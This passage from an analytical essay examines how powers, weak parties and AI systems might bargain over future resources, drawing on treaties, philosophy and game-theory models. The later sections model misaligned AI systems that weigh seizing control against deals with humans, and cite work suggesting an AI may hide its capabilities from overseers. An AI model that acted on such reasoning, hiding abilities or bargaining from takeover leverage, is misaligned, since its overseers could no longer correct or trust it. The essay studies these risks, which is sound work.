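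Forethought sees advantages in keeping at least two systems. People could compare them and perhaps move between them, and no single system could impose its values everywhere.

Whether parties should divide territory or share control depends partly on the risks of each arrangement. Suppose two parties have equal shares of 100 units and square-root utility. If they divide the territory, each uses 10 of its 50 units for defence and keeps 40. If they share control, they need no defence, but with probability *q* one of them captures the system and takes everything. If each is equally likely to be the one that does so, joint control is better for both as long as *q* is below about 36 per cent. But a party that would be the victim of any capture should accept joint control only if *q* is below about 11 per cent. The weaker party therefore has more reason to insist on its own territory, provided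 it can defend it.

Joint control is more attractive to a party that cares about what happens everywhere. A community that wants to prevent suffering gets little from owning half the stars if the other half may contain any amount of it. Under joint control, it could ask for a ban that applied to all of space. But if the partners maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, a party with 30 per cent of the weight might get nothing. They could instead use a weighted Nash solution or give each other vetoes over certain uses.

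finm's post also drew a more basic objection from Michael Dickens. If the two powers trusted each other enough to build a superintelligence together, he would much prefer them to agree not to build one until there was broad consensus that they could do so safely.

### Who is negotiating now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main agreement about who may own the stars. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, and many of them have never launched a rocket. It bars nations from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. Two powers that divided the galaxies between them would therefore break the treaty unless they first withdrew, which takes a year's notice.

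The treaty is less clear about private property. It makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it, so a firm can't lawfully operate there without a government's approval. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own resources they extract from asteroids. Lawyers disagree about whether this is compatible with the treaty's ban on appropriation, and the treaty didn't set up a court to decide.

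The United States and China are negotiating about AI, but not about shares of the future. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from September 2026 in which both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

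When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). American restrictions on advanced chips remain in dispute. A concession on chips could change each country's chance of winning an AI race, and so its share in any later bargain, even if nobody mentions the long-term future.

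In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force and does not divide future profits or resources.

The proposals for an international AI project come closer to a division of control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The ownership shares would be as follows:

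| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy shares | 23% |

Only countries could vote, in proportion to their ownership. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, almost exactly the combined share of the other eight founders. But if companies bought the entire 23 per cent and their shares were excluded from the vote total, the United States would have 67.5 per cent and would need only the agreement of five other founders.

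Forethought suggests that the allies form a coalition before they approach the United States. Together they could withhold chips and the machines that make them, which gives them power that they might not have separately. That power may offset the disadvantage described by the joint-bargaining paradox, in which nine equal parties would get a ninth each, but a coalition of eight would have to share a half.

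Countries outside the project would have little influence. They would share 10 per cent of the ownership, half of it divided equally and half by population, so India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get roughly 1 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

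The draft treaty would be temporary, and its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, a country that could seize the project's computers would have a much better fallback than it had when it joined. Forethought would therefore place half of the data centres outside the United States, give every founder's leaders access to kill switches, and divide the encrypted model among the founders so that no country could run it alone.

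## What happens to those with no bargaining power

A party that would get nothing if talks failed can still do well if the others need its consent. Suppose two powers, A and B, and a third party, C, are dividing 100 units, and all three have linear values. If the talks fail, A and B get 10 units each and C gets nothing. If a deal requires all three to agree, Nash's solution divides the surplus of 80 equally, so A and B get 36.7 units each and C gets 26.7. If A and B can make the deal without C, they get 50 each and C gets nothing.

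A better fallback would help C much less than a seat does. If C already had a seat, raising its fallback to 10, the same as the others', would increase its share only from 26.7 units to 33.3. Weak parties therefore lose most when someone decides who will take part, before anyone makes an offer.

A formal vote is not enough to protect C, because A and B might be able to go ahead without C's agreement. Under Ray and Vohra's version of Nash's solution, C would get only 5 units if A and B could secure 95 without C, but would still get 26.7 if they could secure no more than 70.

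A and B each gain 13.3 units by excluding C, so they have a reason to find out whether they can. C is safer if it controls something they need, such as a chip factory, or can disrupt a deal it has not signed, but animals and future people can do neither.

### The exclusion objection

If just terms are whatever self-interested parties would accept, it is hard to see what is unjust about leaving C out. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume imagined an extreme case, in which humans lived among rational creatures so weak that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that being humane would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted to take. *Hume on Resentment* notes that such creatures could still resent their inferior status.

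Hume believed that humans stood in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans in the same way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in treating them. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it hard to tell how Hume could have shown that this treatment was unjust as well as inhumane.

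Gauthier accepted that his theory left out animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth. In a passage that Sugden quotes, he wrote that they "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". According to Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022), Gauthier told readers to trust the theory even when their moral intuitions conflicted with it.

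Being useful does not guarantee bargaining power. A dairy cow contributes a great deal to a farm, but the farmer can take her milk without her agreement. The same could be true of digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, if their owners could force them to work.

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan objects to basing people's rights on what they can contribute. Whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A person who cannot read may be a productive farmer in one society and unemployable in another. The choice between these societies is therefore a question of justice, which can't be settled by a theory that covers only existing contributors. His alternative is to base rights on features of the individual, such as needs, that don't depend on being useful to others.

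Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) argues that social contract theories confuse two questions: who chooses the principles, and whom the principles are for. A baby's inability to negotiate is no reason to ignore its interests. *Beyond the social contract* (Nussbaum, 2004) applies this criticism to contracts for mutual advantage among rough equals, which leave out people with disabilities, poor countries and animals. Countries are now far from equal. *Mutual Advantage and Global Inequality* (Nussbaum, 2005) cites United Nations figures that put the ratio of incomes in the richest and poorest countries at 3 to 1 in 1820 and 72 to 1 in 1992.

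Impartial theories can also leave people out. A veil of ignorance protects someone only if the people behind it might turn out to be in that person's position, and Rawls set aside permanent disabilities that prevent someone from being a cooperating member of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that disability challenges theories based on hypothetical agreement or reciprocity as well as those based on mutual advantage.

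### Whether the powerful would bargain for the weak

One reply is that powerful people care about others. Parents would demand something for their children, and a country with many animal lovers might insist on protections for animals.

Even mild concern for the powerless can help them if the powerful have diminishing returns from resources. Suppose A and B have 50 units each and logarithmic utility, and each gives C's utility a tenth of the weight it gives its own. If they decide separately how much to give C, each hopes the other will give, and C gets 4.8 units in total. If they agree on C's share together, each can make its gift conditional on the other's, and C gets 9.1. With linear utility, the same concern would give C nothing, because A and B would always rather keep a unit than give it to C.

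If only A cares about C, that concern can also weaken A's bargaining position. B can leave A to provide everything C needs, or threaten to mistreat C unless A makes concessions, as Alice did to Bob with her animals.

People also care much more about some of the powerless than about others: many love dogs, but few would give up much for fish. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that a severely disabled person whose parents have died may have nobody powerful left who loves them. She also objects to making anyone's survival depend on whether a stronger person feels loved enough, since the stronger person could then abuse them without losing anything.

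In *Justice through trust*, Francis and Silvers (2005) suggest basing the social contract on trust instead of bargaining. People who produce nothing can still trust others, and everyone benefits from living in a trusting society. Eriksson doubts that this would persuade self-interested people to share, because productive people can supply trust too.

### Whether anyone could become weak

Another reply is that the powerful might protect the weak as insurance, because they could become weak themselves. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that a system of mutual advantage can also benefit people who do not contribute. In his later model, which Eriksson describes, people meet repeatedly in pairs, and one person in each pair produces a good and offers the other a share. Some recipients can destroy the good if they dislike the offer, while others are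 incapacitated and have to take what they get. Anyone who offers an innocent partner less than half loses their own claim to a share, so nobody has a selfish reason to be greedy.

Everyone in the model is incapacitated some of the time, so equal sharing can benefit them all. Eriksson reports that even a person whose partners were always incapacitated would gain from a rule of sharing with everyone, as long as that person was also incapacitated more than about 29 per cent of the time.

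She argues, however, that the able could do better still by excluding those who will never recover. For example, suppose 10 people out of 100 are permanently incapacitated, and each of the other 90 is incapacitated one year in five. In a typical year, 72 people work and produce 10 units each. If the 90 have square-root utility, these are the guaranteed yearly amounts they would value as much as each rule:

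| Rule | Worth to each of the 90 |
|---|---|
| Workers keep what they produce | 6.4 units |
| Everyone gets an equal share | 7.2 units |
| Everyone except the permanently incapacitated gets an equal share | 8 units |

The 90 would most like to exclude the 10, but they prefer sharing with everyone to sharing with nobody. They would include the 10 only if they could not identify them. Even then, if more than a fifth of the population were permanently incapacitated, the others would rather share with nobody. This is discouraging for animals and future people, who are easy to identify and could vastly outnumber everyone at the talks.

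Sugden offers a more hopeful account of how protection might last. He describes British workers who took up collections for any colleague who fell ill. In his model, a worker who refuses to contribute loses the right to receive help. If the group also treats permanently disabled members as deserving help, anyone who refuses to help them loses the same right, so workers have a self-interested reason to help them.

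But self-interest doesn't explain why the group would adopt that rule. Sugden thinks the rule could come from a sense of humanity instead, and that this wouldn't weaken the obligation. In Hume's day, every British parish had a legal duty to relieve the destitute, however philosophers classified that duty.

Van Schoelandt distinguishes three objections to mutual advantage: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's model answers the first by showing that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes the second and leaves the third to further research. If the future is divided only once, how likely the vulnerable are to be protected matters more than whether their protection is possible.

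### A minimum set before the talks

The powerless could also have claims that nobody may bargain away. Nussbaum's *capabilities approach* bases such claims on a being's dignity rather than its productivity. She argues that each person should reach a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as being able to live a healthy life, and she extends a similar idea to animals.

This can cover everyone, but it gives up the attempt to derive justice from self-interest. Eriksson makes the same complaint about Vanderschraaf, arguing that if Vanderschraaf requires contributions only from people who can make them, he relies on a moral assumption that self-interested people would have no reason to accept.

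The replies protect different groups:

| Group | The powerful care about them | The powerful could become like them | A minimum set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor countries | To some extent | Only if a rich country could fall far behind | Yes |
| Animals | Some species | No | Yes, if it includes them |
| Future people | Mostly their own descendants | No | Yes, if someone reserves resources |
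| Digital minds | Uncertain | Only if humans might become digital | Yes, if it includes them |

Guaranteeing each individual a minimum has the same weakness as equal shares per person, because someone who made enough copies of a digital mind could use up all the resources. Reserving a fixed total would avoid this, but each mind's share would shrink as the number of minds grew.

Vanderschraaf suggests that mutual advantage without a contribution requirement might include too many beings rather than too few, because it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. Including more beings also doesn't determine how much each of them should get.

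### Floors, fallbacks and trustees

Bargaining theory can represent protection for C in several ways. A *floor* excludes every agreement that gives C less than a set amount. An arbitrator could also treat C as though it had a better fallback than it does, or give a seat to a *trustee* who bargains on C's behalf. With A and B's fallbacks still at 10, the results are:

| Arrangement | A and B each | C |
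|---|---|---|
| No seat for C | 50 | 0 |
| No seat, but a floor of 10 units | 45 | 10 |
| A trustee with a veto, and a fallback of 0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| A trustee with a veto, and a fallback raised to 10 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Raising C's fallback without including C in the talks helps C only if it would really receive the 10 units when the talks failed. If a court could enforce C's claim, A and B would have only 90 units to divide, and the result would be the same as with the floor.

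A floor that applies only to agreements can stop the powers from reaching one. In the earlier race with a 10 per cent risk of destruction, the powers' fallbacks were 72 and 18 units. With a floor above 10 units, no agreement could leave both better off than racing, so the attempt to protect C could put everyone in more danger. To avoid this, the floor would also have to apply to the winner of a race, which is harder to enforce.

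A trustee might be disloyal, and animals or future people can't dismiss one who betrays them. A and B together save 26.7 units if the trustee agrees to give C nothing, so they could offer a large bribe. Trustees may also misunderstand the needs of those they represent. A trustee for wild animals, for example, would have to decide whether to preserve their habitats or reduce the suffering that predators and disease cause there.

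The egalitarian solution gives more to parties who need more resources to reach the same level of wellbeing. Suppose C needs three units for each point of utility that A or B gets from one. Nash's solution still gives C 26.7 units, which are worth only 8.9 points. The egalitarian solution gives C 48 units and the others 26 each, so everyone gains 16 points. If C were instead a digital mind that got three points from every unit, the same rule would give it only 11.4 units. Utilities would be especially hard to compare between such different beings, and the rule includes C only if C is a party to the bargain.

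Each of these remedies leaves A and B with less, so at least one of them has to want it, and one might be enough. If A can bind itself to reject any deal that gives C less than 10 units, B will accept 45 units, because that is still much better than its fallback. A then gives up only 5 of the 10 units that go to C. But B could also commit to keeping 50, and A would then have to give up all 10 units itself or lose the deal.

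Representatives for the powerless already exist, but they depend heavily on other people's support. In 2001, Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations to review bills for their long-term effects. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor. In New Zealand, a 2017 law made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the government and one by local Māori tribes. The river gained this protection because the tribes had pressed their claims for more than a century.

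### When nobody needs most people's labour

Most people alive today have some bargaining power because others need them. Employers need workers, and governments need soldiers and taxpayers. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, English workers won higher pay even though Parliament passed laws to hold wages down.

AI could reverse this. Suppose a worker and an owner can produce 100 units together and nothing apart, so each gets 50. The owner then buys machines that can produce 60 units without the worker, while the total with the worker stays at 100. The worker's share falls to 20 if the 60 units are the owner's fallback, or to 40 if they are an outside option. Once the machines can produce all 100 alone, the worker gets nothing in either case, because the owner loses nothing if the worker strikes.

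Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if robots can replace all labour, the share of income going to the robots' owners will rise to 100 per cent. People without capital would then have to rely on public or private transfers. They might lose political leverage too. A government that taxed robots would not need ordinary taxpayers, and one with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Most people would go from having weak bargaining power, because their consent matters, to having effectively none.

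Some human work might keep its value because people may prefer a human priest, athlete or nurse even if a machine could do the job as well. Economists also point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but this does not guarantee a living wage. An owner of land and energy has no selfish reason to employ a worker if the resources needed to feed that worker would produce more when used to run machines.

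A stronger objection is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners receive large transfers in many democracies, partly because they vote. Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and put much of the revenue into a publicly owned fund. Its government could have lived largely off oil and ignored its citizens, but it did not. However, the governments in these examples still needed people to work and serve in the army. Pensioners also have the support of younger voters who expect to grow old themselves.

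Supporting everyone might also be very cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today, so owners with only a little concern for others could make everyone rich by present standards. But they might still not give that much. In 1970, the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid, and most of them have never reached it.

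If labour loses its value, people will have more leverage before this happens than afterwards. They could use that leverage to demand votes over how governments use AI, or shares in the companies that own the machines. The owners might accept such terms while they still needed workers, but they would have less reason to keep them later. For the terms to last, someone other than the owners would have to control the courts and the police.

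## Bargaining when AI systems are the stronger party

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system became stronger than every human government, it could refuse to bargain and take what it wanted. The most that humans could get from a deal would then be as much as the AI would lose by taking everything by force.

Suppose an AI is certain to win a conflict over 100 units, but fighting would use up 8 of them. Its fallback is 92, so it will reject any deal that gives humans more than 8. If humans would get nothing from a conflict and both sides value units linearly, the Nash bargaining solution gives humans 4.

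This ceiling falls as the AI's advantage grows, because a much stronger party loses less in a fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, therefore limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to far stronger systems, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills.

When the sides are more equal, Goldstein sees the same obstacles to a deal as in a race between human powers: disagreement about who would win, and shifts in power that make promises hard to trust. AI systems may also have no cities or civilians, so there would be fewer obvious limits on fighting that both sides could respect.

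### Two illustrative deals

Suppose an AI slightly more capable than people would have a 20 per cent chance of taking control if it tried, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything by accident. Otherwise, humans would stay in charge. The AI might offer not to try if its developers promise not to delete it and agree to a split of future resources, with 75 per cent for humans and 25 per cent for the AI. If both sides value resources linearly, this split is Nash's solution. Without a deal, humans would expect 70 per cent and the AI 20 per cent. The deal gives each side that expected share plus half of the 10 per cent that a conflict would be expected to destroy.

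Suppose the AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of taking control and would destroy everything if it failed. The same calculation gives it 99.95 per cent and leaves humans with 0.05 per cent. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, describes a similar case in which the AI offers humans 0.1 per cent because they have a small chance of stopping it. According to *Agenda*, this deal is vastly better for humans than a fight they would almost certainly lose, but having to accept such terms would be a sign that alignment had already failed catastrophically.

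These figures are only illustrations, and shares need not follow the odds so closely. If humans had square-root utility in the first example, Nash's solution would give them 64 units instead of 75. If the two sides wanted different things, each might get most of what it wanted.

Better safety work would improve the human fallback. If the developers had countermeasures that cut the AI's chance of taking control from 20 to 5 per cent, and the risk of accidental destruction stayed the same, the fallbacks would be 85 for humans and 5 for the AI. Humans would then get 90 units, 15 more than before. An AI company that expected to make such deals would have a selfish reason to invest in security and monitoring.

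A deal with one AI would not be enough if developers kept building others like it. If each new system could demand a quarter of what humans had left, humans would have about 32 of their original 100 units after four deals.

The value of a small share depends on what the parties are dividing. With 0.05 per cent of the reachable universe, everyone could be extremely rich. But farms now cover about a third of the world's land, so 0.05 per cent of the Earth could not feed today's population. Until humans could use resources elsewhere, they would need a much larger share of the Earth, and the AI might want the planet's land and energy for its own expansion during that period.

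### When a peaceful deal leaves humans worse off

Even a deal that both sides prefer to conflict could leave humans worse off than they were before AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this possibility. In biology, *mutualism* is a relationship that benefits both partners. The model requires only that AI systems act as if they had goals, whatever their inner states.

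Humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and humans get a fraction *x*. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Without human cooperation, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of the full level, so a higher *θ* means the AI depends less on humans.

If the talks fail, humans lose part of the wellbeing they had before AI. The AI can use all the resources, but only at productivity *θ*, and conflict costs it a further fraction *γ* of its maximum output. For an AI that does not care about humans, the disagreement payoff is therefore *θ* − *γ* of its maximum output. A deal that keeps humans productive gives it 1 − *x*. It prefers the deal only if

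x < 1 − θ + γ.

Humans need some share *x*ₕ of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Mohseni's first theorem is that the AI will accept a deal that leaves humans better off than they were before AI only if *x*ₕ is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. In one of his examples, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so humans need a third of them, or 33.3 units out of 100.

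| AI's productivity without humans | Cost of conflict to the AI | Ceiling on the human share | Enough to match life before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60 | Yes |
| 80% | 10% | 30 | No |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | No |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1 | No |

When the AI needs nothing from humans, the ceiling is what the AI would lose in a conflict. Greater capability raises the AI's output with and without human help in the same proportion, so it does not directly lower the ceiling. But it can shrink the loss from conflict relative to the AI's output. If humans can destroy a fixed amount equal to 10 per cent of the AI's output today, that amount will be only 0.1 per cent once the AI produces a hundred times as much.

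The AI's risk of losing can be treated as part of this cost. If a self-sufficient AI has a 90 per cent chance of seizing all 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, its fallback is worth 90 units, the same as if it were certain to win but fighting cost 10 units. The ceiling on what it would concede is therefore 10 units, and this falls to 0.1 units if its chance of winning is 99.9 per cent. The ceiling approaches zero as victory becomes certain, unless fighting would still be costly in other ways.

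How much humans get, up to the ceiling, depends on bargaining power, which in Mohseni's model means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get only the amount that keeps them productive or the amount that matches their fallback, whichever is larger. If 5 units would keep them productive and conflict would cost them half the wellbeing they had before AI, they would get about 12.7 units, far below the 33.3 they need, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

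Mohseni also considers a hypothetical path on which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. On this path, humans fall below their earlier standard of living when the AI can produce only about a third of its full output alone, although terms that benefit both sides remain possible until it can produce two thirds.

Economic growth could greatly reduce the resources needed to satisfy humans. If humans could use resources a hundred times as productively, they would need only 1 unit, and a 10 per cent loss from conflict would leave room for a good deal. But an indifferent AI that could win without any loss would still gain by keeping that unit. Mohseni adds that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

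An AI that cared about humans might give them more than they could get by bargaining. How much it would have to care depends on whether its goals are satiable. The required alignment approaches perfection if the value of each extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to humans, keeps rising as the AI becomes more capable. Less alignment can be enough if the AI's goals are satiable.

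Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will become independent and will lose little from conflict. He also accepts that an AI with no use for anything humans have might leave them alone, in which case they would keep what they had. The danger comes from an AI that doesn't need humans but wants their resources.

### Why a selfish AI might restrain itself

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He considers an AI that does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which humans produce. If humans can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then asks what would restrain an AI too powerful to punish.

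Suppose the AI could seize 100 units this year, but humans would then produce less for it, so it could take only 20 in each later year. If it took 40 units a year instead, they would keep producing as before. Let *δ* be how much the AI values a unit next year relative to one now. Seizing 100 units now is worth 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ) in total, while taking 40 a year is worth 40/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers restraint when *δ* is above 0.75. When *δ* is 0.9, for example, restraint is worth 400 units and seizure is worth 280.

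If several AI systems each controlled their own territory, humans could move some of their production to a rival that took less. If one AI controlled everything, they could not leave, but they would have little reason to produce much if the AI would just take it. The AI would therefore have what Thompson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, calls an *encompassing interest* in human output. It would tax people, as a self-interested autocrat would, instead of looting them.

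Even an AI with only one opportunity to steal might trade. Humans could produce just enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance for more. Suppose the AI would gain 10 units from trade, or 6 from ignoring humans and putting its effort elsewhere. It would pay in advance if a unit received after the delay was worth at least 0.6 of a unit now.

Thompson concludes that full predation occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could double its resources every year by building more machines might prefer one unit now to anything less than two next year. Its *δ* would then be 0.5, and in the example it would seize everything.

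Thompson's standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low. He accepts that the same reasoning would apply to an AI that enslaved people and gave them food, education and healthcare because this made them more productive. By Mohseni's standard, that would be a failure if people had been better off before AI.

### Whether humans would still produce anything useful

When humans cannot punish the AI, all of Thompson's protections depend on the AI wanting something humans produce. He also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect of its work, and suggests that people might bribe it to stop. But they would need to offer it something it valued.

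Thompson expects human work to stay useful mainly because of comparative advantage, which lets even a party that is better at everything gain from trade. The AI might save its limited computing power for interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to people. But it might prefer their land to their labour. If trade with a town were worth 2 units a year to the AI, and machines on the same land would produce 20, it would gain more by evicting the town unless eviction took too many resources.

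The threat to withhold production has the same weakness. Refusing to mine zinc prevents an AI from stealing the mined metal, but the AI can still take the land that contains it.

Comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to the AI's output. Mohseni points out that for the AI to gain from keeping them, what they add must be worth more than the share they need. If human help raised output from 98 to 100 units but humans needed 10 of those units, an AI that could win a conflict without losing anything would rather do without them.

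Even valuable work would give people little leverage if the AI could get it from many groups. Mohseni shows that identical groups would undercut one another until each got only its fallback. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply chain for computing, could do much better. In one example, a group of 5 per cent of the population needs no goodwill from the AI until the AI can produce more than 92 per cent of its output alone. Everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier.

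Horses are a discouraging precedent. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can see such a change coming and negotiate beforehand.

### Legal rights for AI systems

One proposal is to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace before they become the stronger party. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect AI systems to be misaligned by default and warn of violent conflict with humans. They propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts and own property, mainly to protect people, regardless of any moral claims digital minds may have.

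*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that present law is likely to leave humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, although conflict harms both. An AI with secure rights could gain from repeated trade, and it would lose those gains if it attacked.

Suppose an AI would gain 30 units from a successful attack on humans, or 5 units a year from trading with them. If it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now, the future trade it would lose by attacking is worth 45 units, so it does better by staying at peace. If trade is worth only 3 units a year, the loss is 27 units and the AI does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them.

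*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related situation in which human authorities can trust an AI or try to stop it first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Peace can be stable if the AI expects confrontation to leave it worse off, though mutual fear could still lead to conflict. If the AI expects to gain or break even, peace is not stable.

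*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making it a crime to delete an AI and giving AI systems ownership of their own weights and the computing resources they need to exist. It argues that AI systems would seize power mainly because humans can turn them off, so these rights would make a violent takeover inefficient. The rights might reassure an AI that only wanted to survive, but one that wanted more resources could still gain by fighting. They would also weaken humans' bargaining power, which comes partly from the threat of turning AI systems off. The paper therefore proposes extending the rights gradually as both sides show they can be trusted.

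Negotiating such terms would require information that neither side can safely reveal. *Agenda* asks how an AI could disclose a takeover plan without its developers using the information against it. One idea is to have a trusted delegate for each side negotiate in a sealed system, with only the result published and the delegates' memories then erased. Mohseni finds that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned system may have a reason to hide its abilities.

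If humans expect to get less once the AI is stronger, they may halt its development even when both sides could gain from continuing. An AI could avoid this loss if it could bind itself to terms that would still hold after it becomes stronger. Mohseni recommends building ways to make such commitments while humans can still halt the transition, because afterwards the AI could demand better terms for itself.

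### Whether property rights would bind a stronger agent

A claim to a galaxy is worth nothing unless someone enforces it. An AI stronger than every government could ignore ownership records, or it could legally persuade people to sign away everything they own.

AI systems might have reason to respect human property if they need property rights themselves. The website RNWY credits a writer named Assadi with the argument that if a group of AI systems seized human property, each would have to fear that the others would seize its property next. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might do better to work, invest and buy them than to risk a revolution.

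RNWY supports this with the example of War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which it says collapsed because abolishing property destroyed economic coordination. The government seized grain, and peasants responded by planting less. In 1921, the government replaced the seizures with a tax, much as Thompson's model would predict. But the Bolsheviks needed the peasants to grow food, so their experience is weak evidence about cases where the stronger side doesn't depend on what the weaker side produces.

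AI systems could also respect one another's property and ignore ours, much as Spain and Portugal ignored the inhabitants of the lands they divided at Tordesillas. Seizing human property would be dangerous to the AI systems only if each saw an attack on humans as a sign that it might be next, rather than as an exception for outsiders too weak to retaliate.

Property rights might survive more easily if the strongest AI systems obeyed the law because their developers had trained them to. Existing owners and governments would then have good reasons to keep today's rules. Mohseni describes the economist Robin Hanson's related hope that humans could live on income from their property under laws that both humans and AI systems accepted, but replies that such laws need an enforcer once humans have no leverage. If another AI enforces them, its treatment of humans depends on its own goals. A restraint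 built into the AI that owns everything else is itself a form of alignment.
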